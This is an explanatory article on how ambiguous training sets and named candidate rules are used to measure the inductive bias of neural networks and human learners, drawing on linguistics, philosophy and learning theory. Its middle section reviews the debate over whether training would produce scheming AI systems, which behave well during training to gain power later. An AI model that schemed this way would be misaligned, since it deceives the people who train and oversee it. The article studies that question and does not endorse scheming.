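# Ambiguous training sets and the use of candidate rules to test inductive bias

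## What ambiguous training sets and candidate rules are

An ambiguous training set is a collection of examples that fits at least two rules, where the rules give different answers to some new question. Researchers in machine learning and linguistics build these sets deliberately and give them to a learner, usually a neural network but sometimes a person. They name a few of the rules that fit the examples, called candidate rules, and then test which one the learner follows on questions where the rules give different answers. Because the examples don't determine those answers, the learner's answers are evidence of its inductive bias, meaning its tendency to prefer some rules over others.

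Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What They Do When in Doubt*, introduce the idea with a quiz. If f(3) = 6, what is f(4)? The answer is 6 if f is constant, 7 if f adds 3, and 8 if f doubles its input. Any other number is also possible, because for every number there is some function that takes 3 to 6 and 4 to that number.

The *training set* is the set of examples a learner learns from, each an input with its correct output. In this quiz, it holds one example, the pair (3, 6). A learner's *generalisation* is what it does on inputs outside the training set, and the word also refers to the rule that describes this behaviour. If a learner answers 8 for f(4) and 10 for f(5), its generalisation appears to be 2x, though two answers are not enough to be certain.

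A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it prefer one rule over another that fits the training set equally well. "Prefer" here describes a regularity in the learner's answers and does not imply that a network weighs the alternatives. *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) explains that a bias can exclude some functions altogether or merely favour some over others. A bias can also change, since earlier training can affect how a network generalises from later examples.

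A *candidate rule* is a rule that fits the training set and that the experimenter names before testing. The candidate rules together form the experiment's *candidate set*. For example, if the training set contains only f(3) = 6, the experimenter might name the constant 6, x + 3 and 2x. The rule x² − 3 also fits, but it is an *unlisted rule* because the experimenter did not name it. A *disambiguating test* consists of new inputs on which the candidate rules give different answers. Here the input 4 is enough, because the candidate rules give 6, 7 and 8, while the unlisted rule gives 13.

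### The test in general form

Kharitonov and Chaabouni put the design in a few lines of notation. Let T be a training set of n pairs, each an input xᵢ with its output yᵢ, and let H be a set of further inputs, xₙ₊₁ to xₖ, which the experimenter holds out of training. Take two rules, C₁ and C₂, such that

- C₁(xᵢ) = C₂(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i from 1 to n, and
- C₁(xᵢ) ≠ C₂(xᵢ) for at least one i from n + 1 to k.

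T is ambiguous between C₁ and C₂ because the two rules agree on every training input. They disagree on at least one input in H, which makes it possible to tell which rule the learner follows. The experimenter trains the learner on T, presents the inputs in H, and compares the learner's answers with those of each rule. Researchers score this comparison in several ways. The method also works with more than two candidate rules, but using two keeps the notation short.

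The networks in *What They Do When in Doubt* handle strings of symbols. In one task, the training set is a single example that pairs a string of a's with a string of twice as many b's. If the example is ten a's and twenty b's, the test inputs are strings of seven to thirteen a's. A network that has memorised its one output always produces twenty b's. Given twelve a's, a network that adds ten produces twenty-two b's, and a network that doubles produces twenty-four. All three rules fit the training example because each gives twenty b's for ten a's.

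A network that never learned its training examples has not generalised from them, so its answers on H are weak evidence of a choice between C₁ and C₂. Experimenters therefore check separately that the network has learned the training task, often using new examples that are ambiguous in the same way as the training examples.

### Where the design comes from

The design comes from the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, an argument about how children learn grammar that the linguist Noam Chomsky developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Its standard example is the English yes/no question. In *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) use the sentence "My walrus can giggle", which becomes "Can my walrus giggle?" At least two rules produce that question. One moves the first auxiliary verb (a helping verb such as *can* or *will*) to the front of the sentence. The other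 moves the main verb's auxiliary, wherever it appears. The rules give different results for "My walrus that will eat can giggle". Moving the main verb's auxiliary gives "Can my walrus that will eat giggle?", while moving the first auxiliary gives the ungrammatical "Will my walrus that eat can giggle?"

Chomsky held that children may never hear a sentence that distinguishes these rules, but still adopt the structural one. In *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation*, Crain and Nakayama (1987) tested this claim by eliciting yes/no questions from thirty children aged three to five, and concluded that children do form structure-dependent rules. If the speech children hear fits both rules equally well, their preference must come from the children themselves.

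That inference is the core of the argument, but Chomsky's conclusion was stronger. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) sets out the reasoning in five steps. A learner has to find the correct generalisation within a space of hypotheses. The input is finite, noisy and sometimes ambiguous, and does not rule out most of the competing hypotheses. Learners still reliably arrive at the correct generalisation. It is not obvious how a general-purpose learning procedure could do this. Therefore, learners must have biases specific to language.

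Critics have mostly disputed the claim about the input. Warstadt and Bowman (2020) recount the exchange in *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?* Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz searched collections of natural speech and found sentences of the supposedly missing kind. Julie Anne Legate and Charles Yang replied that such sentences are too rare to affect learning. Legate and Yang put them below 0.1% of the sentences adults say to children, while Yang and colleagues count 0.22% in their own material. Florencia Reali and Morten Christiansen objected more broadly that the rest of the language supplies indirect evidence for structural rules, so it is a mistake to search for one decisive sentence type. The dispute is still open. In tests by Yang and colleagues, neural networks did better than chance on constructions of this type after only 10 million words of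 text, which is evidence that innate grammar is not the only possible route. With more text, however, the networks improved less efficiently than children do.

Researchers can avoid much of this dispute by leaving the decisive examples out of a training set, which nobody can do with the speech a child hears. McCoy and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions and withheld every question whose subject contains a relative clause, such as "that will eat". They kept statements with such subjects in training, as material for a copying task, because a network that had never seen such a subject could reasonably have treated it as impossible. The objection about indirect evidence is harder to avoid. The experiment's artificial language reused the same phrases in different positions, and McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that this is itself a possible cue to structure. A training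 set can be ambiguous between two rules for the test sentences and still contain material that nudges a learner toward one of them.

In *Learning Phonology With Substantive Bias*, Wilson (2006) taught human participants a language game in which a *k* sound turns into a *ch* sound, as if *keep* became *cheap*. Some participants heard the change only before the vowel of *cape*, which fitted both a narrow rule for that vowel alone and a broader rule that also covered the vowel of *keep*. They extended the change to the vowel of *keep*. Participants whose examples had the vowel of *keep* did not extend it to the vowel of *cape*. This asymmetry matters more than either result alone, because a general readiness to extend any pattern would have produced extension in both directions. Wilson called the procedure the "poverty of the stimulus method", and linguists who work with neural networks adopted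 both the procedure and the name.

They also loosened its connection with innateness. If a network has already been trained on a great deal of text, a preference that the ambiguous examples do not supply may well come from that earlier training. Warstadt and Bowman relied on this possibility when they asked whether training on raw text can give a network a preference for structural rules that carries over to a new task. So "the preference comes from the learner" means that it comes from the learner's state when the ambiguous training began, which may include the effects of earlier training. Some recent studies use the method but drop the original question altogether. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) train a model on one language with evidence for a structural rule, continue training it on English with such evidence removed, and test whether the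 preference carries over. They state that they borrow the experimental setting and claim nothing about the debate over human learners.

### The learners

Several kinds of learner recur in this research. Kharitonov and Chaabouni compared the following networks:

- An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates an internal memory as it goes.
- A CNN (convolutional neural network) slides small filters along the sequence, so that each step combines only neighbouring symbols.
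- A transformer uses attention, a mechanism that lets the computation at each position draw directly on other positions in the sequence; most current language models are transformers.

Other experiments start from a *pretrained language model*, a network that has already learned to predict words in a large body of raw text. Researchers then *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. In a test of inductive bias, this smaller set is the ambiguous one. A *reinforcement learning agent* learns by acting and receiving rewards, so its candidate rules are often goals that would have earned the same rewards during training.

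A network's starting weights are usually random, and so is the order in which it sees the training examples. The *seed* is the number that fixes these random choices in one training run, and experimenters vary it to run the same setup many times. McCoy and colleagues trained 100 networks for each combination of six designs and two artificial languages, 1,200 in all, and found that networks of the same design often generalised quite differently. Most LSTMs with an attention mechanism did badly at choosing the main verb's auxiliary, but one was nearly perfect. Anyone who had trained only that one would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the design. Kharitonov and Chaabouni ran each learner with 100 seeds, and Warstadt and Bowman ran 20 for each of their experiments. An inductive bias here is a property of a setup, and it shows in how often the runs end up with one rule rather than another.

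### Naming the rules in advance

One reason to write down the candidate rules before testing is that they determine which inputs are worth testing. Suppose the candidates in the quiz are 2x and x² − 3. An input of 4 separates them because the first gives 8 and the second gives 13. At −1, both rules give −2, so that answer doesn't show which rule the learner is using. The same problem occurs with sentences. In "My walrus that can eat can giggle", both question rules put *can* at the front, so McCoy and colleagues scored only sentences in which the two auxiliaries differ.

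The other reason to name candidate rules beforehand is to guard against self-deception. Suppose a learner answers 11 for f(4). An experimenter who had named no rules beforehand could notice that 5x − 9 takes 3 to 6 and 4 to 11, and announce a bias toward 5x − 9. Some such rule fits whatever the learner answers, so the claim could not have failed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), critics in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries already complained that hypotheses "could always be adjusted artificially" to fit any amount of data. Votsis, in *Objectivity in Confirmation*, quotes Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober: "Accommodation is easy." Statisticians call one form of the practice HARKing, for "hypothesizing after results are known". *On “Confirmatory” Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* notes that researchers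 can do this unintentionally, and describes public, time-stamped registration of study plans as a guard against it.

Some philosophers have doubted that the timing matters in itself. John Stuart Mill thought that successful predictions impress mainly the ignorant, and John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". In Keynes's view, a hypothesis that comes before the data usually has some independent ground, and its support comes from that ground rather than from the timing. This seems right as far as it goes, so a rule that an experimenter notices late can still be useful. The rule 5x − 9 gives 16 for f(5), and it fails if the experimenter now asks for f(5) and the learner gives a different answer. But the experimenter cannot count the learner's earlier answer of 11 as a test that the rule has passed.

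Researchers choose the candidate rules, and the list can be incomplete even when it is named in advance. Kharitonov and Chaabouni say that their training sets fit infinitely many generalisations. They picked rules that reflect biases useful for processing language and known in humans, or that seemed reasonable on other grounds, and they report that these rules covered much of the networks' behaviour. In one of Warstadt and Bowman's four experiments, 6 of the 20 trained classifiers sorted the test sentences by a consistent pattern that neither listed rule predicted.

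Even when a model's answers match a listed rule, the model may be following another rule that isn't listed. Warstadt and Bowman tested question formation by asking a model to tell acceptable questions from unacceptable ones. They realised that it might succeed without any grasp of sentence structure, by looking for a word like *who* directly before an auxiliary, as in "who is". They therefore added acceptable questions with phrases like "who went", where that shortcut fails. They could do this because they had thought of the shortcut, and they concede that other surface rules nobody has thought of probably fit their results too.

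## Why a finite training set fits infinitely many rules, and what follows

In the quiz with f(3) = 6, every number was a possible answer for f(4). A little algebra shows that something similar holds for any finite set of numerical examples. Suppose a training set has n examples with different inputs, x₁ to xₙ, and a polynomial p(x) gives the correct output for each of them. (Some polynomial always does, because one of degree n − 1 or lower passes through any n points with different inputs.) Now consider

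p(x) + c(x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − xₙ),

where c is any number. At each training input one of the brackets is zero, so the added term disappears and the output is still correct. At any other input no bracket is zero, and the added term changes the answer by an amount proportional to c. Each value of c gives a different rule, so infinitely many rules fit. For any single new input, some value of c also produces whatever answer one likes.

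In the quiz, p(x) can be 2x. The family is then 2x + c(x − 3), which gives f(4) = 8 + c, and most of the rules mentioned so far belong to it:

| c | Rule | f(4) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 6 | 6 |
| −1 | x + 3 | 7 |
| 0 | 2x | 8 |
| 3 | 5x − 9 | 11 |

The rule x² − 3 appears too if x + 1 takes the place of c.

Infinitely many rules still fit after a second example. If f(4) = 8, then c must be 0 in the family above. But 2x + c(x − 3)(x − 4) fits both examples for any value of c, and it gives f(5) = 10 + 2c. Philosophers call it *underdetermination* when the evidence doesn't single out one rule. Scientists face a harder version, because an accepted theory may have a rival that nobody has thought of.

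### Finite but enormous numbers of rules

A finite training set fits infinitely many rules only if something in the problem has no limit. In the algebra above, c can be any real number, and in Kharitonov and Chaabouni's tasks, strings can be arbitrarily long. If the inputs and outputs both come from finite lists, the number of rules is finite and can be counted.

A rule that maps k input bits to one output bit must give 0 or 1 for each of the 2^k possible inputs, so there are 2^(2^k) such rules. A training set with m distinct examples settles m of the outputs and leaves the other 2^k − m open, so 2^(2^k − m) rules fit it.

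Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, use bowls of oatmeal to illustrate how several rules can fit the same data. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are 2^3 = 8 kinds of bowl. Someone who has tasted six kinds knows whether each of those is tasty. Each of the other two could be tasty or not, so 2^2 = 4 rules for which bowls are tasty fit what that person knows.

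For each untasted kind, two of the four rules give "tasty" and two do not. The same even split occurs for any k and m, as long as some input remains unseen. If a rule fits the examples, reversing its output on one unseen input gives another rule that fits, and reversing it again restores the original. The fitting rules therefore form pairs, and exactly one rule in each pair gives 1 on that input.

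With 20 input bits there are 1,048,576 possible inputs. A training set of a million distinct examples covers more than 95% of them, but the number of rules that still fit the training set is 2^48,576, which has more than 14,000 digits.

### Why a learner needs a bias

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that neither logic nor experience justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. There is no contradiction in the course of nature changing tomorrow, and arguing that such expectations will work because they have worked before assumes that the past is a guide to the future.

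The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made a similar point about machines in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980). A learner with no bias starts with every possible rule, discards those that conflict with the training set, and treats the rest alike. By the pairing argument, the remaining rules always split evenly on an unseen input. Further examples reduce the number of rules, but the split stays even until that input appears in the training set. An unbiased learner can therefore only repeat what it has seen. Mitchell concluded that learning requires bias, and urged researchers to make their programs' biases explicit and ask what justifies them.

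In the 1990s, David Wolpert proved a result that covers biased learners too. It belongs to a group of results with the name "no-free-lunch theorems". Call the true rule the target. Wolpert showed that if one averages over all possible targets, every learner has the same error rate on inputs outside its training set. For yes/no questions, that rate is one half. In symbols,

E[L(A(S))] = 1/2,

where A is the learner, S is the training set, L is the share of unseen inputs that the learner gets wrong, and E is an average in which every target counts equally.

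The oatmeal example can be checked by hand. Suppose a learner predicts that neither of the untasted kinds is tasty. Of the four remaining targets, one makes both predictions right, two make one of them right, and one makes both wrong, so the average error is one half. Any other pair of predictions gives the same counts, even a pair chosen to contradict every pattern in the first six bowls.

Wolpert took the theorem to mean that all learning algorithms are equivalent, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald report that some philosophers have read it as a radical form of Hume's scepticism. But the theorem averages over all the possibilities as if they were equally likely, which *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) identifies as the crucial step. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023) explains that under a uniform distribution, the answers in the training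 set don't change the probabilities of the answers outside it. A learner that has seen six bad bowls has therefore learned nothing about the other two. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe this as an assumption that learning is impossible and find no good reason to make it, which seems right.

With unequal weights, some learners are more accurate on average than others. Suppose the six tasted kinds were all bad, and there is a 70% probability that the other two are both bad, with 10% for each of the three alternatives. A learner that predicts "bad" for both will be right 80% of the time on average, and one that predicts "tasty" for both will be right 20% of the time. In a later paper, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert explains that a learner generalises well to the extent that its assumptions align with the targets that actually occur.

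So the theorem supports the conclusion that no learner does well on every target, but not the stronger conclusion that all learners are equivalent. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard algorithms take a bias as a separate input, in the form of a class of rules to choose from. One can then justify the algorithm relative to that class. Picking the rule with the fewest training errors is a better method than picking the one with the most, even though the class may not contain a good rule.

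### Grue, quus and the simplest rule

Favouring the simplest rule that fits is an obvious choice of bias, but which rule is simplest can depend on how the rules are written. In the family 2x + c(x − 3), the rule with no extra term is 2x. The same family can also be written as 6 + d(x − 3), where d = c + 2, and then the rule with no extra term is the constant 6.

Nelson Goodman gave the classic version of this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Given some future date, an object is *grue* if someone examines it before that date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green and also grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The two rules differ on emeralds that nobody examines before the date, which would be green under the first rule and blue under the second.

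"Grue" seems artificial because its definition mentions a date. Goodman answered by defining a partner word, *bleen*, which applies to blue objects examined before the date and to green objects not examined before it. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would need "green" defined as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen". That definition also mentions a date, so neither definition is simpler in itself.

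Goodman proposed that people should rely on "entrenched" words, those with a long record of use in predictions. This describes human practice fairly well, but there is no obvious reason why a neural network's generalisations should depend on which words people have used in the past. Experimenters usually choose candidate rules that look simple in ordinary words or school algebra, and these may be quite different from the functions that are easy for a particular network to compute.

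Saul Kripke raised a related puzzle in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), about a rule that someone is already following. Define x *quus* y as x + y when both numbers are below 57, and as 5 otherwise. Suppose a person who has never added a number as large as 57 now works out 68 + 57. The answer should be 125 if the person has always meant addition by "plus", and 5 if they have always meant quus. All their past answers fit both rules. Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about the person determines which rule they meant. Remembered instructions don't help, because they can also be given a quus-like reading. The person's tendency to answer 125 doesn't help either, because people also have tendencies to make mistakes, and a tendency doesn't determine which answer would be correct.

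The puzzle applies to disambiguating tests because a learner that matches a candidate rule on every test input also matches countless quus-like rules that differ from the candidate on other inputs. Anyone with a copy of a network can run it on more inputs, which makes networks easier to study than people in this respect, but each further test is also finite. If a network adds eight-digit numbers correctly and gets nine-digit numbers wrong, its outputs alone don't show whether it is making mistakes in addition or correctly following a different rule.

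### Solomonoff's reply

Ray Solomonoff offered a way to tame the dependence on language in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference* (1964). Write each rule as a program for a universal computer, meaning one that can imitate any other computer. A rule's complexity, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, and its starting weight is roughly 2^−K. One way to motivate the weights is to imagine writing a program by tossing a coin for each bit. A particular program of 10 bits then turns up once in 1,024 attempts, and each additional bit halves the chance. (Researchers also use description lengths to score a trained network's preferences, which is a separate use of the idea.)

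The choice of computer now plays the part of the choice of language, and its influence has a limit. For any two universal computers U and V, and any rule r,

K_U(r) ≤ K_V(r) + c,

where c is the length of a program that makes U imitate V. The important feature of c is that it doesn't depend on r. If a speaker of "green" and a speaker of "grue" each build a computer around their own vocabulary, the two machines can disagree about the complexity of a rule only by a fixed number of bits.

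With enough data, that disagreement stops mattering. If Solomonoff's method predicts an endless sequence of bits from a computable source, its expected squared errors over the entire sequence add up to at most (K ln 2)/2, where K is the complexity of the source. Switching to a computer that needs 100 more bits to describe the source raises this limit by only about 35.

With little data, the constant can determine which rule gets more weight. A difference of 100 bits can change the relative weight of two rules by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30, and a single example such as f(3) = 6 does nothing to offset it. Any rule also has a very short program on some universal computer. If the training set is ambiguous, the constant's effect persists however large the set is, because examples that fit two rules equally well don't change their relative weights. Solomonoff's method also cannot be carried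 out exactly, because no program can calculate K for every rule.

Even so, the theory shows which targets dominate Wolpert's average. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* bounds the share of bit strings that have short descriptions. If one picks a string of n bits at random, the probability that some program at least k bits shorter than the string produces it is at most 2^(1 − k), which is less than one in 500,000 for k = 20. A target's list of yes/no answers is such a string, so almost all the targets in the average have hardly any pattern to find. If real problems tend to have short descriptions, a learner that favours short descriptions can do much better than the theorem's average of one half.

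### When more data helps

A training set may be ambiguous because it is small, or because the rules agree on every example from its source. More data from that source helps only in the first case.

For a finite list of rules, it is possible to work out how much data is enough. Let H be the list, with |H| rules in it, and suppose that the true rule is one of them and that each example is an independent random draw from one source. Call a rule bad if it gives the wrong answer on more than a share ε of the inputs from that source. A bad rule fits one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, and it fits m of them with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that even one of them fits all the examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). To keep this probability no higher than δ, it is enough to have

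m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Suppose there are 1,000 candidate rules, and an experimenter wants 95% confidence that every rule that fits all the training examples is right on at least 95% of inputs. Then ε = δ = 0.05, and the formula gives (6.91 + 3.00)/0.05, or about 198.1, so 199 examples are enough. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules, so 337 are enough for a million rules.

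The derivation doesn't require the rules to be simple. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* notes that this sort of guarantee holds for any bounded set of hypotheses. The guarantee comes from restricting the list of rules, which is itself a strong bias. Without such a restriction, the formula becomes useless. If H contains every rule from 20 input bits to one output bit, the formula requires about 14.5 million examples, although only 1,048,576 different inputs exist.

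The guarantee also covers only inputs from the source that supplied the training set. If two rules disagree on a share q of that source, the probability that m random examples include no disagreement is (1 − q)^m. Legate and Yang estimate that at most 0.1% of sentences separate the two English question rules. At 0.1%, a learner needs 2,995 sentences for a 95% chance of encountering at least one that separates them. That is a modest number, but a single sentence may have little effect on a learner that tolerates some errors.

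If q is zero, (1 − q)^m equals 1 for every m, and no amount of data from that source will separate the rules. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger gives a simple case in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). A network learns to sort pictures into two classes, one of blue objects of one shape and the other of red objects of a different shape. It could be sorting by colour or by shape, and any number of further pictures of the same kind would fit both rules. Testing the network on one picture with the colours swapped would show which rule it follows. Hubinger reports that networks consistently sort by colour.

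In ambiguous training sets of the kind McCoy and colleagues built, q is zero by design. A preference that appears in such an experiment therefore does not indicate that the network had too few examples. The preference might well disappear if the training set included a few of the withheld cases, but the experiment would then measure something else.

### From counting rules to estimating probabilities

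Most of the rules that fit a training set give bad answers on new inputs. Whether a learner will therefore probably end up with a bad rule is central to a dispute about *scheming*, in which an AI system behaves well during training because doing so helps it gain power later.

In the talk, Hubinger observes that a system with the goals its developers want and a system that only pretends to have them would behave identically in training, so inductive bias would decide which one training produces. As a first estimate, Hubinger compares the number of possible systems of three types. There is essentially one way to have exactly the developers' values. There are more ways to aim to find out what the developers want and do it, and still more to have an unrelated goal and pretend to share theirs. Hubinger uses the count as a rough guide to which type is easiest to specify, but concedes that researchers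 understand the inductive biases of machine learning poorly.

Joe Carlsmith sets out a similar argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023). Suppose training rewards a system for collecting gold coins. A system that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to do well, such as getting gold coins or getting the reward itself. A schemer could want almost anything in the long run, including paperclips, staples or happiness, and would collect coins in training to further that goal. In this sense there are "more" possible schemers than non-schemers, so we should expect training to produce a schemer unless we have reason to think otherwise.

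Carlsmith doesn't fully accept this version, which he calls the strict counting argument. It assumes that training is equally likely to select each individual system, but the types may differ in ways that affect selection. If a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, that is weak evidence about where Bob ate, because he may prefer Mexican food. Training could also cancel a large imbalance quickly. Carlsmith imagines 2^100 scheming goals for every other goal, and supposes that one training step can cut the options in half. A hundred steps would then cancel the imbalance, and a large training run may have more than a million.

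Carlsmith is persuaded by a looser, "hazy" version of the argument, which he calls "unprincipled and informal". In this version, many different goals could lead to scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. In *Scheming AIs*, he estimates an overall probability of about 25% that a goal-directed system would scheme if it had somewhat more than human ability, understood its situation and was trained by the standard methods of 2023. He based this figure on his judgement of many considerations rather than on a count.

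Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). Far more functions memorise a training set and fail elsewhere than generalise from it, so by the same reasoning neural networks should almost never generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 sums. With 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers, 19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) functions get every training sum right. A function chosen at random from these would be right on about one new sum in 20,000, but the actual network generalised.

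Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data, so an inability to represent such functions can't explain why networks generalise. Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues that show this. Goldstein's group rewarded networks for mistakes on a separate set of examples, which produced networks with near-perfect training accuracy that did no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training produced a network that was right on 98.5% of the test data, even though the bad networks were close by in the space of possible weights.

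Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when we know of no reason to favour one. Its results depend on how we divide up the outcomes. If the outcomes are the six faces of a die, each has a one in six chance, but if they are all the angles at which a die could come to rest, dice should often balance on a corner.

The parody shows that the strict argument is invalid as it stands. It does much less to support the essay's own estimate that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less, because removing an argument for a high probability doesn't establish a low one. Belrose and Pope need their separate claims about inductive bias to support that estimate, such as the claim that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little. They state these claims briefly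 in the essay and leave the detailed case for later.

Hubinger replied that the parody counts functions when it should count the ways of implementing them. Suppose that every program is a string of N bits and that all strings are equally likely. A rule that takes L bits to write leaves N − L bits free to vary without affecting the output, so 2^(N − L) strings implement it. Storing the answers to 992 sums takes about 14,200 bits. If a program that adds takes 1,000 bits, then programs that add outnumber programs that store the answers by more than 2^13,000 to one. So for the same training set, we would predict that the network will memorise if we count functions, but that it will add if we count programs.

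It is less clear whether counting programs brings back the argument for scheming. One commenter on the essay argued that it does, because "the goal is" followed by arbitrary bits is a shorter specification than "the goal is helpfulness". Another asked why counting would still matter once simpler goals have more weight, since a few very simple goals might then have most of it. Both positions depend on assumptions about how a trained system would store a goal. Neither commenter had measured how many parameter settings of a real network lead to scheming.

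Carlsmith instead argued that it would have been reasonable to take memorisation seriously before anyone knew how neural networks behave, and that this uncertainty wasn't a mistake just because memorisation didn't happen. He also said that good evidence about inductive biases could quickly outweigh any count. The two sides are therefore closer than they appear from their numbers, since both would replace the count with a measurement of those biases.

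What they lack is a *measure*, a way of assigning weight to the possible rules. Let w(r) be the probability that training produces rule r. Then

P(bad rule, given that the rule fits) = (total w of the bad rules that fit) / (total w of all the rules that fit).

The probability of a bad rule equals the proportion of bad rules only if the weight w is the same for every rule that fits. Suppose 1,000 bad rules and one good rule fit a training set. With equal weights, the probability of a bad rule is 99.9%. If the good rule has 10,000 times the weight of each bad one, the probability falls to about 9%.

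If infinitely many rules fit, it may be impossible to give them equal probability. Probabilities have to add up to one, but if every rule on an endless list has the same probability, the total is zero when that probability is zero and infinite otherwise. Carlsmith acknowledges the difficulty in a footnote, where he says that the space of goals seems to need a measure and that "count" is a loose approximation to one. He adds that a real computer allows only finitely many settings of a network's weights, so a literal count is possible. But giving each setting equal probability would still be an assumption about training.

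For continuous quantities, uniform weights are possible but not unique. *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle (a straight line between two points on the circle) is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning here until someone says how the chord is chosen, and different methods give different probabilities. Picking the two endpoints at random gives 1/3. Picking a random point along a radius and drawing the chord through it at a right angle to the radius gives 1/2. Picking the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle gives 1/4.

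The post's author still thinks a count provides some evidence, but less the further it is from how systems are really trained. A commenter objected that under almost any reasonable measure, goals compatible with human survival would make up a tiny share of possible goals. The author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and gave an example of how selection can overturn such a count. Most possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would presumably produce one without legs, yet evolution has made legs common.

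For a neural network, the weight of each rule in the formula depends on the architecture, the starting parameters, the order of the examples and the method used to adjust the parameters. Researchers can estimate these weights by experiment. They have compared how often training finds a given function with how often random parameters produce it, and Hubinger reports that the two frequencies are similar. Training on an ambiguous set with many seeds is a more modest version of the same idea. If 80 of 100 runs follow one candidate rule, that fraction estimates the rule's weight in that setup. Counting the candidates can't replace these runs, because naming two rules doesn't give each a 50% chance, and naming eight more wouldn't make either of them less likely.

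## How candidate rules are chosen and scored

To estimate how often training leads to each rule, an experimenter must first choose the candidate rules and then decide what counts as following one. Kharitonov and Chaabouni give the clearest account of both choices. They also use extremely ambiguous training sets, some with only one example.

### Four tasks and the rules they compare

All four tasks use strings of symbols. In this table, l is the length of the training string and m is the length of a new one.

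| Task | Training examples | Candidate rules |
|---|---|---|
| Count or memorise | l a's give l b's | Count: m b's. Memorise: always l b's |
| Add, multiply or memorise | l a's give 2l b's | Add: m + l b's. Multiply: 2m b's. Memorise: always 2l b's |
| Hierarchical or linear | aaaabaaaa gives b, and three similar strings | Hierarchical: the middle symbol. Linear: the fifth symbol |
| Compose or memorise | Each of 40 symbols gives its partner; for M of them, "thrice" plus the symbol gives the partner three times | Compose: "thrice" triples every symbol. Memorise: "thrice" does nothing to the other symbols |

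The reasons for choosing these rules vary. Counting is useful for language because a program may have to process sentence structure written out as a string. The hierarchical rule represents the structural bias that many linguists think children bring to grammar. Composition, the ability to combine known parts in new ways, is central to how people use language. There is a weaker case for including addition and multiplication, which seem to be on the list mainly because they are the obvious arithmetic alternatives.

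None of these reasons concerns how the networks work, and rules that aren't on the list also fit the training data. For example, the pair of l a's and l b's also fits a counting rule that gives 2m − l b's for an input of m a's. So Kharitonov and Chaabouni's claim that their list covers much of the networks' behaviour has to be tested, and their results support it for only some networks.

In the counting task, the training string had 10, 20, 30 or 40 a's, and the test strings were up to ten symbols shorter or longer. In the add-or-multiply task, the training string had 5, 10, 15 or 20 a's, and the test strings were up to three symbols shorter or longer.

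In the hierarchical task, every string has one symbol in the middle and the same number of identical symbols on each side, four in training and between two and six in the test. The rules disagree on *aabaa*, where the middle symbol is b and the fifth is a. They agree on *aaaaa*, and half of the test strings are like this, so they can't show which rule a network learned. The test also can't distinguish the hierarchical rule from one that outputs the rarer symbol, or the only symbol if all are the same. Both rules fit the training set and agree on every test string, because the middle symbol is the rarer one whenever the symbols differ, so a network that ignored position could count as hierarchical.

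In the composition task, M was 6, 24 or 36, and the test used "thrice" with the symbols that had appeared only on their own in training. Memorisation is an odd rule here. With M = 36, it triples 36 symbols and leaves the other four unchanged, although the only difference between the two groups in the training set is that those four never appeared with "thrice".

### The fraction of perfect agreement

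Kharitonov and Chaabouni tested LSTMs with and without attention, CNNs and transformers. Each network had an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output one symbol at a time. In the main experiments, the encoder and decoder each had one layer. The networks went through the training set 3,000 times. To discourage memorisation, they used *dropout*, which randomly ignores parts of the network at each training step, with a probability of one half. They trained each setting with 100 random seeds.

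The simpler of their two scores is the *fraction of perfect agreement* (FPA), which is the share of seeds whose answers match a candidate rule on every test input:

FPA(C) = (seeds that match C on every test input) / (all seeds).

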